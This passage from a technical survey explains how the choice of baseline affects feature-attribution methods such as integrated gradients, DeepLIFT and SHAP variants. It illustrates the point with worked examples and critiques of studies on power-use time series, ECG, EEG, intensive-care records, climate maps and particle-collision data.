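- Frequency space records how strongly the series oscillates at each frequency, and zero means that a frequency is absent.
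- Time/frequency space does the same for successive short stretches of the series.
- Decomposition space splits the series into parts that add up to it, such as a trend and a daily cycle, and scores each part separately.

In one example from ElectricDevices, a data set of household power use, DeepLIFT gave scores to stretches without any consumption. These scores vanished in min-zero space because DeepLIFT with a zero reference multiplies by the reading, and those readings were now zero. However, a classifier may recognise a fridge by the pauses between its cooling cycles, in which case the pauses should receive scores. Min-zero space prevents this, just as a black baseline prevents black objects from receiving scores.

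To start integrated gradients from "off", the analyst also has to keep the stored minimum in the baseline. If every entry is zero, including the extra one that holds the minimum, the inverse transformation turns the baseline back into the all-zero normalised series. Integrated gradients then still starts from average consumption and only divides the credit differently. Occlusion doesn't have this problem, since it changes one reading at a time and leaves the stored minimum alone. Integrated gradients accepts any baseline, including a series filled with its own lowest value, although Rezaei and Liu suggest that it can't simply use the minimum.

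Changing the extra entry, which stores the minimum, shifts the whole series, so this entry often gets a very large score. Rezaei and Liu leave that score out for this reason, but the remaining scores may then no longer satisfy completeness. For a model that outputs only the third normalised reading, 2.24, the spike gets a score of 2.68 and the stored minimum gets −0.45. Without the stored minimum's score, the scores add up to more than the model's output.

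They tested nine attribution methods on two types of network and eight data sets. "Faithfulness" is the share of series whose predicted class changes after a program sets all features with non-negligible scores to zero in the chosen space. Sparsity, in brackets below, runs from 0 for equal scores everywhere to 1 for a single non-zero score. These are the results for DeepLIFT on a ResNet:

| Data | Original series | Min-zero | Difference | Frequency |
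|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen appliances | 61% (0.94) | 65% (0.96) | 84% (0.96) | 88% (0.78) |
| ElectricDevices | 100% (0.67) | 67% (0.77) | 99% (0.65) | 98% (0.60) |
| Earthquakes | 82% (0.87) | 79% (0.90) | 90% (0.67) | 100% (0.62) |
| Engine noise (FordA) | 52% (0.58) | 51% (0.44) | 51% (0.43) | 97% (0.92) |

Min-zero space gave sparser explanations for the first three data sets, in which zero originally meant no consumption or no event. Rezaei and Liu take this as support for their choice of space, but a series that is often at its minimum gets many scores of exactly zero there, so the formula already favours sparsity. The engine-noise result is more persuasive because both measures improved strongly in frequency space, where a sound should be easiest to describe.

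The fall in faithfulness on ElectricDevices from 100% to 67% doesn't prove that the min-zero explanation is worse, because the test also changes with the space. The test replaces a reading with average consumption in the original series and with minimum consumption in min-zero space. A reading's plain gradient is the same in both spaces, yet its measured faithfulness on ElectricDevices fell from 100% to 85%. The new replacement value must account for most or all of that fall.

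Zero can also produce impossible series in the new spaces. In difference space, the power series becomes (−0.45, 0, 2.68, −2.68, 0, 0). If occlusion sets the rise of 2.68 to zero, the fall of 2.68 remains, and the appliance ends up using −6 units of power.

In decomposition space, every part has the same gradient at each time step, because the inverse transformation adds the parts together. To correct for this, Rezaei and Liu remove each part in turn and multiply its scores by the resulting drop in the model's confidence. For a network that predicted whether the temperature at Los Angeles airport would rise or fall in the next hour, the ordinary explanation highlighted the last few readings. The explanation in decomposition space also indicated that the network relied mainly on the largest cycle in the data.

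### TSHAP and the reference prediction

Le Nguyen and Ifrim work with the original readings and choose the background data by the model's output. Their method, TSHAP, slides a window along the series and treats the readings inside it as one feature and all the others as a second feature. The window's Shapley value is

$$\varphi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) - f(\text{window missing}) + f(\text{window only}) - f(\text{all missing})\big]$$

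where values from a background series replace whatever is missing. The first two terms give the effect of adding the window last, and the other two give the effect of adding it first. With several background series, TSHAP averages the results. It then divides each window's value by the window's length, and a reading's score is the average over all windows that contain it.

The background can decide whether a window seems important. Suppose f is the probability of "fridge" and equals 0.99 for the series:

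| Background | All missing | Window missing | Window only | φ(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a fridge | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.395 |

With only two features, the calculation needs few model runs. A series of 200 readings, with a window of 20 and steps of 5, gives 37 windows, which need 76 runs for each background series. The Shapley values are exact for each window against the rest of the series, but not for all the windows together. For example, if a prediction of 1 needs three separate windows and falls to 0 when any of them is missing, each window gets ½, for a total of 1.5. Shapley values for the three windows in a single game would be ⅓ each.

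TSHAP can also blur an important stretch into its surroundings, because a window that only partly overlaps the stretch still gets credit. A second version, TSHAP-ROI, joins neighbouring windows whose values exceed 10% of the highest one and calculates a single value for the combined region.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim require the model's average prediction on the background to match a stated reference value. For a two-class classifier, they set the reference at 0.5, so the explanation shows why the prediction differs from even odds. For a model that predicts a quantity, the user chooses the reference, and the background can consist of training series with predictions close to it. An engineer who wants to know why a predicted load is 120 instead of the usual 80 would use series with predictions around 80.

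They consider four backgrounds for classifiers:

- the training data
- an all-zero series
- the centroid, which is the average of all training series, reading by reading
- the balanced centroid, which averages each class separately and then averages the results, so that a large class doesn't dominate

The last three are much faster to use because each is a single series. But a series halfway between two classes won't necessarily get a prediction halfway between them, because the model isn't linear.

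The model's predictions for the background series can also average 0.5, and so satisfy the rule, when the model is confident about every series. For example, it might give half of them a probability of 0 and the other half a probability of 1. For a prediction of 0.95, the scores then average two different comparisons, one with the first half, where they sum to 0.95, and one with the second, where they sum to −0.05.

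### What changing the background did

Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared the backgrounds on artificial series for which they could define the correct scores. Each series had two stretches of sine wave in an otherwise silent signal. They wrote the model by hand instead of training a network. It counted the waves, added the two frequencies and checked whether the total was above 60. A wave's correct score was its frequency minus 30, so waves with frequencies of 20 and 50 should score −10 and +20. The first wave makes a total above 60 less likely, and the second makes it more likely.

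The table shows the cosine similarity between TSHAP's scores and the correct ones. It is 1 when their patterns match perfectly and negative when they tend to point in opposite directions. The threshold background was a specially built series with two waves of frequency 30.

| Background | Probability of its predicted class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | −0.174 |
| Balanced centroid | 1.00 | 0.646 |
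| Centroid | 0.99 | 0.708 |
| Training data | 0.62 | 0.906 |
| Threshold | 0.54 | 0.911 |

The two backgrounds closest to even odds did best, as the rule predicts. But the predicted probability doesn't fully explain the results, since the all-zero series and the balanced centroid have the same probability and performed very differently.

The all-zero background also failed partly because of how the experiment defined correct scores. Those scores compare each wave with a frequency of 30, whereas an all-zero background compares it with silence, so even a slow wave raises the total. When Le Nguyen and Ifrim had the model output the total frequency itself and set the reference value to 0, the all-zero background gave a cosine similarity of 0.922. It matched that reference because a silent series has a total frequency of 0. With a reference of 80 and background series with totals between 75 and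 85, the similarity was 0.941.

They then turned to five real data sets and MiniRocket, a faster version of ROCKET. None of the three single-series backgrounds met the 0.5 rule, so they used the training data instead. TSHAP had the highest average in their faithfulness test, 0.213 compared with 0.027 for random scores. But the test replaced the highest-scored 10% of readings with zero, the value they had just shown to be informative. On the Wine data, random scores did better than TSHAP (0.154 compared with 0.059), so this test is not a reliable way to tell which explanation is right.

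*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared zero with the centroid on five other data sets with four classifiers, and mostly found little difference. Both of its tests use the order of the scores to decide which readings to replace, and a background can change the sum of the scores without changing their order much. In a preliminary trial, using several random training series as the background improved the results only marginally and took much more computation.

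Larger differences appeared in a few cases, including MiniRocket on GunPoint, a data set of hand movements. In that case, the centroid did better on one test and zero did better on the other. The first test replaces readings with those of an average series from another class. If two classes are equally large, the centroid lies halfway between their averages, so it may do better on this test because it resembles the replacement values. The second test assumes that the model was trained on noisy data, but Papadeas and colleagues avoided such training because noise harmed classifiers other than neural networks. Their conclusion that the centroid was better wherever the difference was substantial is therefore too strong.

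### Filling a gap realistically

A baseline must also fit the readings that stay in place. *TS-MULE* (2021) lists several replacements from earlier work, including zeros, local or overall averages, noise, straight-line interpolation and pieces of other series. After z-normalisation, zero is the overall average, so replacing the spike in the power series with either leaves a small bump of 1 unit. Interpolating between the neighbouring readings removes the spike completely, because the appliance was off before and after it.

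In a temperature record, a stretch of zeros would be a flat line at the average temperature, with a sudden jump at each end. Sivill and Flach (2022) try to avoid such jumps in *LIMESegment*, a version of LIME for time series, with a method called realistic background perturbation. Richards (2023) uses the method on data from wearable devices in *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection*, and describes it as splitting the series into frequencies, picking one that is strong and varies little over time, and filling the gaps with the corresponding wave. In the temperature record, that wave could be the daily cycle, so the method would replace a stormy afternoon with an ordinary warm one.

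Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperformed earlier adaptations of LIME on a variety of classification tasks. Besides using a realistic background, LIMESegment also segments the series in a new way and measures the distance between series differently, so the overall result doesn't show how much the background contributed.

The method assumes the steady part of a series is unimportant. If a classifier recognises a faulty engine by a constant hum, the replacement contains the same hum, so removing any segment may leave the prediction unchanged. A wave can also be unrealistic. One of Richards' channels records only whether a person is asleep or awake, as 0 or 1, so a smooth wave would pass through values the device never outputs.

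Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, argue that zeros and noise push a series outside the training distribution. People can easily see an unnatural patch in an image, they note, but may not notice the same fault in a time series. They train a generative model to fill the gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the series, much as BERT fills in missing words in a sentence. In their experiments, this approach identified fewer critical readings than existing methods, but it also used a new search procedure, so the replacement values may not fully explain this result.

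Realistic filling can also give almost no credit to readings that are easy to predict, the same problem Pham and colleagues found with predictable words. Many time series change slowly, so a good generative model can reconstruct a short gap almost exactly. Longer gaps reduce this problem but make it harder to tell which readings mattered.

### Is the centroid a better meaningless series?

Papadeas and colleagues argue that an average series is more realistic than zeros because it reflects the typical behaviour of the data. This holds only if similar events happen at the same time in every series. Suppose the training data consist of two households that each boil a kettle once, at different times:

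| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Reading 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | −0.45 | −0.45 | 2.24 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Household B | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 2.24 | −0.45 |
| Centroid | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.89 | −0.45 |

The centroid has two peaks, each less than half the height of the households' peaks, a pattern that neither household produced. Its standard deviation is 0.63, whereas every normalised series has a standard deviation of 1. With many households peaking at random times, the peaks would flatten out, and the centroid would approach the all-zero series that it was supposed to improve on.

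The centroid makes more sense when a clock or a fixed procedure aligns the series. In Chinatown, one of Le Nguyen and Ifrim's five real data sets, each series has 24 hourly pedestrian counts for one day. Averaging the series gives a believable day, with quiet hours at night and busier ones later. But because this average resembles a real day, it carries information, and a classifier that separates weekdays from weekends may assign it to one class with high confidence. The centroid failed the 0.5 rule on Chinatown too.

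## Heart, brain and intensive-care recordings

A neutral input is even harder to find for a patient, because almost any reading is a sign of good or bad health. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) uses a black image as its baseline for handwritten digits, but argues that it makes little sense to define a patient whose features contain no information. For a prostate-cancer model, it uses the average patient in the training data, so the attribution explains how a person differs from the population. An average works for single measurements such as a blood test, but heartbeats fall at different moments in different people's recordings, so averaging the recordings would flatten the beats.

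### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. Each heartbeat has a small bump called the P wave, then a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex, then a broader bump called the T wave. Some developers still use a flat line as the baseline when explaining ECG models. For example, *CardioLoom* (2026), which presents a general-purpose ECG model, runs integrated gradients from an all-zero recording. It keeps an example only if the scores sum to within 15% of the change in the model's output. This check tests the accuracy of the numerical integration but not whether the baseline is suitable.

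Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, use an ECG recorded at rest as the baseline because cardiologists also judge a recording by how it differs from a normal one. They reject a flat line because no state of the heart produces an ECG made only of zeros. Another reason to avoid zeros is that a stopped heart produces a nearly flat ECG, so a model might treat the baseline as an emergency.

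A resting baseline can give a nonzero score to a feature that has disappeared. Suppose the P wave reaches a voltage of 1 at rest and vanishes during exercise, and the model's output falls by 2 for each unit increase in voltage at that moment. The missing wave scores (0 − 1) × (−2) = +2 against the resting baseline and 0 against a zero baseline.

The two recordings rarely start at the same point in the heartbeat, however. In this simplified example, the walking recording starts during a T wave and the resting one starts just before a spike:

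| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Reading 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Resting, as recorded | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 2 | −6 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| Resting, moved by three readings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heartbeats differ only in the height of the T wave. Without alignment, integrated gradients can also give large scores to the spikes, which are identical. Getnet and his co-authors therefore try every shift within one heartbeat and keep the one that matches best:

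$$s = \arg\max_{p \in \{0,\dots,P-1\}} \left|\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} t_k\, b_{(k+p) \bmod P}\right|$$

Here t is the recording to be explained, which has N readings, and b is the resting recording. P is the number of readings in one resting heartbeat, estimated from the average interval between spikes. In the table, a shift of three readings gives 6 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 38, and the next best shift gives 12.

Shifting the baseline doesn't correct for a change in heart rate. If the heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 150 times during a run, the spikes come every second in the baseline and every 0.4 seconds in the recording. At best, one running spike in five coincides with a resting one. The remaining mismatch is partly evidence of exertion, but integrated gradients can only show it as voltage differences at particular moments.

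Getnet and colleagues tested the method on 54 people who sat, stood, walked, climbed and descended stairs, skipped and ran while wearing a wireless ECG. A ResNet recognised the activity with 98.5% accuracy. They used the sitting ECG as the baseline, divided the interval between spikes into four equal parts and combined the attribution scores in each. The two middle parts, which roughly cover the T and P waves, almost always scored higher than the outer two, which contain the QRS complex.

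Their explanation is that exercise changes the P and T waves more than the spike, so the gradients at the spike are small. The alignment may also contribute. The sum in the formula depends mostly on the tall spikes, so the best shift tends to line them up, which makes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) small there. This could account for the low spike scores in standing people, whose heart rate is close to their sitting rate. In runners, most spikes don't line up, so low scores are better evidence that the network makes little use of the spikes.

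They also compared the three ECG leads, which measure voltage in different directions. The lead across the chest stood out for most activities. This lead also picks up the most noise from the chest muscles, and they conclude that the network used this noise. If so, the network recognises exertion partly from movement rather than from the heart's activity.

The sitting baseline can be a problem when the network predicts "sitting", one of the seven activities. If the network is confident that both the baseline and another recording show sitting, the scores for "sitting" sum to almost zero. The paper doesn't numerically compare this baseline with a zero baseline or an unaligned one. Its heatmaps make medical sense, but they don't show that attributions from the resting baseline describe the network more accurately.

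### Zero and noise in brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's voltages through electrodes on the scalp and has no regular beat to align. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series, to distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people. They cut recordings from 19 electrodes into two-second windows and z-normalised each electrode's signal with the mean and standard deviation of the training data. The network classified 91% of the people correctly.

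They ran integrated gradients from two baselines, an all-zero signal and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The zero baseline represents the absence of signal, while the noise keeps the usual range of voltages but destroys their order in time. They used 100 steps and 4,000 windows that the network had correctly classified as depressed. They then averaged the absolute scores over time, people and the five training runs to get one importance value per electrode.

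The electrode rankings were similar under the two baselines. Šarčević and Frid describe Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of electrodes, as "consistently high", and the highest-ranked electrodes varied little. In their results section, they call the second baseline "subject-specific" and "local", which doesn't match the noise described in the methods, so it is not entirely clear which baselines they compared.

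Averaging absolute scores makes such agreement likely. In a linear model, a reading x with weight w scores wx against a zero baseline and w(x − ε) against a noise value ε. If the readings and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average absolute score is about 0.80|w| with the zero baseline and 1.13|w| with noise. Every electrode's average rises by the same factor, so the ranking can't change. But a single score can change from 0.1w to −0.9w if the reading is 0.1 and the noise value is 1. The agreement therefore supports the ranking of electrodes, but not heatmaps of individual windows. The researchers left out the timing of the scores because it gave no stable pattern.

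The noise is also less realistic than its matched variance suggests. The recordings have 200 readings per second, so they can represent frequencies up to 100 Hz, but a filter had removed those above 40 Hz. If the noise values are independent, their power is spread evenly over the whole range, so about 60% of it is above 40 Hz, where the training data has almost no power.

DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with background data, ranked the electrodes differently from the other methods. With 40 random training windows as background, its tau with them was 0.36 to 0.44, so about 70% of electrode pairs were in the same order. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which scores a network's internal activations, had a tau of 0.93 with each other. DeepSHAP's ranking may differ because of the background, the method itself or the choice of windows, since the 4,000 windows analysed with DeepSHAP were not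 limited to correctly detected depression.

Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, consider zero "often inappropriate" and correct the scores instead of looking for a better baseline. They take one recording x₀, compute its Shapley values by sampling, and add the difference to the scores of every other recording:

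$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{IG}(x) + \big[\mathrm{Shapley}(x_0) - \mathrm{IG}(x_0)\big]$$

This saves repeating the slow Shapley calculation for each recording. It works if the network processes each electrode separately and adds up the results, because changing the baseline then changes each electrode's score by a fixed amount. It can fail if electrodes interact. For the function x₁ · x₂, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) adds 1.5 to the score of x₁ at the input (3, 1) but only 0.5 at (1, 1), so a correction learned from one input would be wrong for the other.

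Kawai and colleagues report that their scores were more reliable than those from the zero baseline on recordings of sleep, alcoholism and epilepsy. The true contributions were unknown, so they measured reliability by correlation with Shapley sampling, which they had also used for the correction. They describe Shapley sampling as baseline-free, although it also needs replacement values.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested explanations more directly in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, using simulated EEGs whose classes differed only in the timing, frequency or scalp location of a known signal. A network that classifies such recordings accurately must be using that signal, so they could check whether an explanation found it. Of twelve methods, DeepLIFT was consistently accurate. Several others, including the plain gradient, gave similar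 heatmaps even after the researchers randomised the labels or the network's weights. The study didn't compare baselines, but the same recordings could show whether a zero or a noise baseline finds the signal better. Agreement between the two baselines on real patients' recordings can't show this, because both could be wrong in the same way.

### Keeping part of an intensive-care record

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) uses 22,988 stays from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Each stay has 32 measurements, such as lactate and blood pressure, over 48 hours. A recurrent network, which processes the hours in order, predicts whether the patient will die in hospital.

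One objection to a zero baseline is that integrated gradients then scales all of a patient's readings down together, so it never tests what happens when the relations between them change. If lactate doubles from 2 to 4, the values halfway along the path from zero are 1 and 2, so lactate still doubles. The scaled-down records may also be unlike any patient's in the training data.

TIMING therefore scales only part of the record and keeps random segments at their real values. Let M be a table with a 1 for each reading to be scaled and a 0 for each reading to be kept. For measurement d at hour t, the score with this mask is

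$$\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x, M) = x_{t,d}\, M_{t,d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\alpha (M \odot x) + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

where F is the probability of the predicted outcome and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The final score is the average over random masks that scale the reading in question:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x, M)\,\big|\, M_{t,d} = 1\big]$$

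By default, each mask keeps 50 segments, each covering 10 to 48 hours of one measurement. TIMING takes only about 0.04 seconds per patient because it draws a new mask at every step of the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for each mask.

The function x₁ · x₂ at the input (3, 1) shows how the masks change the scores. If both features are scaled from zero, each scores 1.5, as in ordinary integrated gradients. If x₂ keeps its real value while x₁ is scaled, x₁ scores 3, which is its occlusion score. If both cases are equally likely, x₁ and x₂ each average 2.25, so TIMING's scores fall between those of integrated gradients and occlusion. The two scores sum to 4.5, although the output is 3. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this loss of completeness but argue that the method benefits from evaluating each reading in many contexts. The factor x_{t,d} remains, so a reading of exactly zero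 still scores zero. The masked records can also be unnatural, for example when lactate jumps from its real value to nearly zero.

Jang and his co-authors introduced their own evaluation metric along with the method. They argue that ordinary deletion tests let opposite effects cancel. If one reading raises the risk of death by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both at once may leave the prediction unchanged, as if neither mattered. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes the K readings with the largest absolute scores one at a time and adds up all the changes:

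$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1$$

Here F gives the probabilities of all classes, and x_k↑ is the record after k removals. A higher value is better. A companion metric, cumulative prediction preservation, starts with the lowest-scored readings, and there a lower value is better. The table gives the CPD for the MIMIC-III mortality model after 50 removals, with standard errors:

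| Method | Removed readings set to zero | Removed readings set to an average |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 ± 0.021 | 0.172 ± 0.011 |
| Single readings kept at random (half of them) | 0.353 ± 0.022 | 0.175 ± 0.011 |
| TIMING | 0.366 ± 0.021 | 0.177 ± 0.011 |

With two classes, the score counts every change in the risk of death twice, because the probability of survival changes by the same amount. The predicted risk therefore moved by a total of about 0.183 with TIMING and 0.171 with integrated gradients. TIMING's lead is about one standard error. Both methods used the same five data splits, so the lead may be more consistent across splits than the standard errors suggest, but the paper reports no paired test. The replacement value had a much larger effect. Using averages instead of zeros lowered the score for integrated gradients by 0.170, about seven times TIMING's lead on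 the same doubled scale.

The gains varied widely on other data. The CPD with zeros rose from 0.752 to 1.578 on simulated boiler faults, but only from 0.405 to 0.409 on freezer power use.

The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. In the mortality task, Extrmask, which learns a mask for each series, scored 0.204 on CPD. On comprehensiveness, which removes a fifth of the readings at once, Extrmask scored 0.234 and TIMING only 0.004. Part of this gap may arise because readings with opposite effects cancel out when removed together. CPD counts every change in the prediction, up or down, but Jang and co-authors warn that a method could inflate its CPD score by alternating readings with opposite effects.

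They also used an artificial data set, Switch-Feature, in which one of three features determines the label at each moment. TIMING again had the highest CPD, at 0.208 compared with 0.196 for integrated gradients. It was less successful at identifying the features that generated the labels. TIMING scored 0.926 on a measure of how many highlighted readings were correct, compared with 0.918 for integrated gradients and 0.978 for Extrmask. On a measure of how many of the correct readings were found, it scored 0.434, compared with 0.851 for ContraLSP, the best method. Jang and his co-authors reply that a trained network need not rely on the features that generated the data. This objection is fair, and Le Nguyen and Ifrim avoided it by writing their model by hand.

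### Changing only the latest hour

A doctor looking at a patient's record at hour 20 can't see hour 21. Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, a paper on a software library, presents a method that respects this limit. Temporal integrated gradients cuts the record off at hour t, keeps all earlier hours at their real values, and moves only the last hour from the baseline to its real values. The baseline is

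$$\bar{x}[{:}t] = (x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, \bar{x}_t)$$

and measurement i at hour t scores

$$\mathrm{TIG}_{t,i} = (x_{t,i} - \bar{x}_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}[{:}t] + \alpha(x[{:}t] - \bar{x}[{:}t])\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\, d\alpha$$

The scores for one hour sum to the change in output from replacing that hour alone, as they do when masking one word at a time. The method then divides them by the size of all the scores, so the published values no longer sum to that change. The library can also cut off the record and run ordinary integrated gradients on what remains, but this moves the earlier hours from the baseline too.

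TIMING and temporal integrated gradients both keep some real values, but they explain different predictions. TIMING explains the prediction from the full 48 hours, and the segments it keeps can come before or after the reading being scored. Temporal integrated gradients explains how each new hour changes the prediction as the record grows. Suppose a model outputs the rise in lactate since the previous hour, and lactate goes from 2 to 6. With zero as the baseline value, TIMING scores the first reading −2 and the second +6, which sum to the rise of 4. Temporal integrated gradients also scores the second reading +6 before rescaling, but it scores the first reading only in a record that ends there, so it misses that reading's −2 contribution to the later rise.

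Enguehard reports no experimental results for the method, and a user still has to choose the baseline value for the last hour. The user could repeat the previous hour's readings instead of using zero. In the lactate example, the second reading would then score 4, which is the rise that the model measures.

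## Baselines that stand for a real situation: climate maps and particle collisions

If the previous hour's readings serve as the baseline for a patient's latest hour, the attribution compares two real states of the same patient, and neither is empty. Several groups argue that a baseline should, in general, provide the comparison the user cares about, even if it then contains signal, which Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to lack.

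In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) make the case for Shapley values. They treat every attribution as an explanation of why the model gave one output rather than another. They show that filling in missing features from background data amounts to averaging many such explanations, one for each background input. In one example, a program recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are male and good at lifting. The applicant whose score they explain is both, so he scores 1.

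| Compared with | Share of applicants | Attribution to being male | Attribution to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who lifts badly | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man who lifts badly | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| A man who lifts well | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all applicants | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The last row matches the scores that Merrick and Taly report for KernelSHAP, a popular program that uses background data. Being male gets little credit because nine in ten applicants are men. A regulator looking for discrimination would compare this man with a woman who lifts well. Her score is 0, so being male would get all the credit for the difference of 1. But the applicants include no such woman, so an average over them leaves out that comparison.

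### One temperature map, four questions

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, demonstrate the effect with a climate network. They used yearly maps of surface air temperature from 80 runs of the climate model CESM2, covering 1850 to 2100. All the runs have the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, but each has its own natural fluctuations. The network takes one map of 10,512 grid cells from one run as input and predicts that year's global mean temperature, averaged over the runs. Averaging removes most natural fluctuations, so the network has to pick out the warming caused by the outside influences. They trained it on 70 runs, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068°C.

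They then explained the prediction of 15.4°C for the 2022 map from one run. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave nearly identical results from the same baseline, but the results differed greatly between baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the attributions | Where the largest scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
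| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The scores in the second row show what made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century, which is what most people would want to know. Those in the first row show why the planet is not at 0°C. By completeness, the scores for the 1850–1880 map would sum to 14.1°C from the same zero baseline, so about 92% of the total for 2022 was already there before most of the warming. The zero baseline also depends on the temperature scale, since zero would mean −273°C if the maps were in kelvin.

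The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of regions, as in a model with two regions that each have a weight of 0.4. Suppose a tropical region has warmed from 26.5°C to 27°C, and a mountain region from −1°C to 2°C. With a baseline of 0°C, the attribution is 10.8 for the tropical region and 0.8 for the mountain region. With the earlier temperatures as the baseline, the attributions are 0.2 and 1.2.

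With a zero baseline, the tropics get the highest scores, but they would also get the highest scores if the network merely averaged the map, because they are the warmest places on it. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the zero-baseline map as a sign that the network has learned how heat stored in the tropics keeps the planet warm.

Their conclusion from the 2025 baseline is better supported. In that year the run had a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern, a natural swing in tropical Pacific temperatures. Temperatures there differed clearly from those of 2022, but the region received little attribution. Since the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) was large, the average gradient must have been small, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the oscillation. The high latitudes also received little attribution against the 1850–1880 baseline, despite strong warming. Mamalakis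 and his co-authors hypothesize that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be reliable predictors.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests how attributions depend on the reference in the Lorenz-63 model of convection. The model's three equations are known, so the expected attribution for a given reference can be calculated directly. Gradient-times-input, which has a built-in reference of zero, agreed well with the calculation constructed the same way. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, which used the average state as the reference, agreed well with their matching calculation. Excluding one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching calculation and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The calculations also differ in whether they integrate along a path, so the baseline does not account for the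 whole gap.

The same paper warns that the system may never reach either reference state. In the Lorenz equations, the all-zero state is an equilibrium that the system never visits in its normal motion, and an average state may never occur either.

### Background events in a particle collider

Physicists searching for new particles have to find rare "signal" collisions among far more frequent "background" collisions from known processes. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to separate the two in about a million simulated events. The signal was a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, and the background came from ten known processes. Each event was a list of numbers such as momenta, masses and the distances between particle jets.

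They objected to an all-zero baseline for three reasons. Some quantities can never be zero. For others, zero is informative, since an angle of 0 on a scale from −π to π is a particular direction. And a list of zeros generally doesn't describe a physical object.

They used background events instead, drawing about 20 from each process. They ran integrated gradients from each of these 200 events to each of 5,000 signal events and averaged the scores. The averages show which features lead the network to distinguish signal events from background events. Averaging also avoids the blind spots of a single baseline event.

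Bardhan and colleagues also tried weighting each process by how often it occurs. This suits the search better, because a detector records the background in those proportions. But common processes then dominate the average. If two of the ten have most of the weight, the average depends mostly on only about 40 events.

Total transverse momentum, the summed momentum at right angles to the beam, ranked first with all three baselines. The momentum of the detected lepton and the missing energy were not among the top features with the zero baseline, although physicists expect both to be high in signal events. Jet masses hardly differ between signal and background, but they ranked in the top five with the zero baseline and the equally weighted average. They ranked much lower with the weighted average.

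To test the rankings, the researchers trained new networks on only the k highest-ranked features. Both averages beat the zero baseline in accuracy and in sensitivity to the new particle until k reached about 15, with the weighted average slightly ahead. This is good evidence that the averages pick useful features, but weaker evidence that they explain the original network. If that network relied on jet masses, a ranking that correctly showed this would still do badly in the test. Removing features from the events gave no clear pattern, which Bardhan and his co-authors put down to overlap between the features.

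### Blood sugar and other columns of a table

In the blood-sugar example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a fatal reading of 0 gets no credit from a zero baseline. Readings that are low but survivable fare even worse. Suppose a model assigns 9 risk points to a reading of 0 mg/dL and takes away one point for every 10 mg/dL up to a normal reading of 90:

| Reading | Risk points | Attribution from a baseline of 0 | Attribution from a baseline of 90 |
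|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| 40 | 5 | −4 | +5 |
| 90 | 0 | −9 | 0 |

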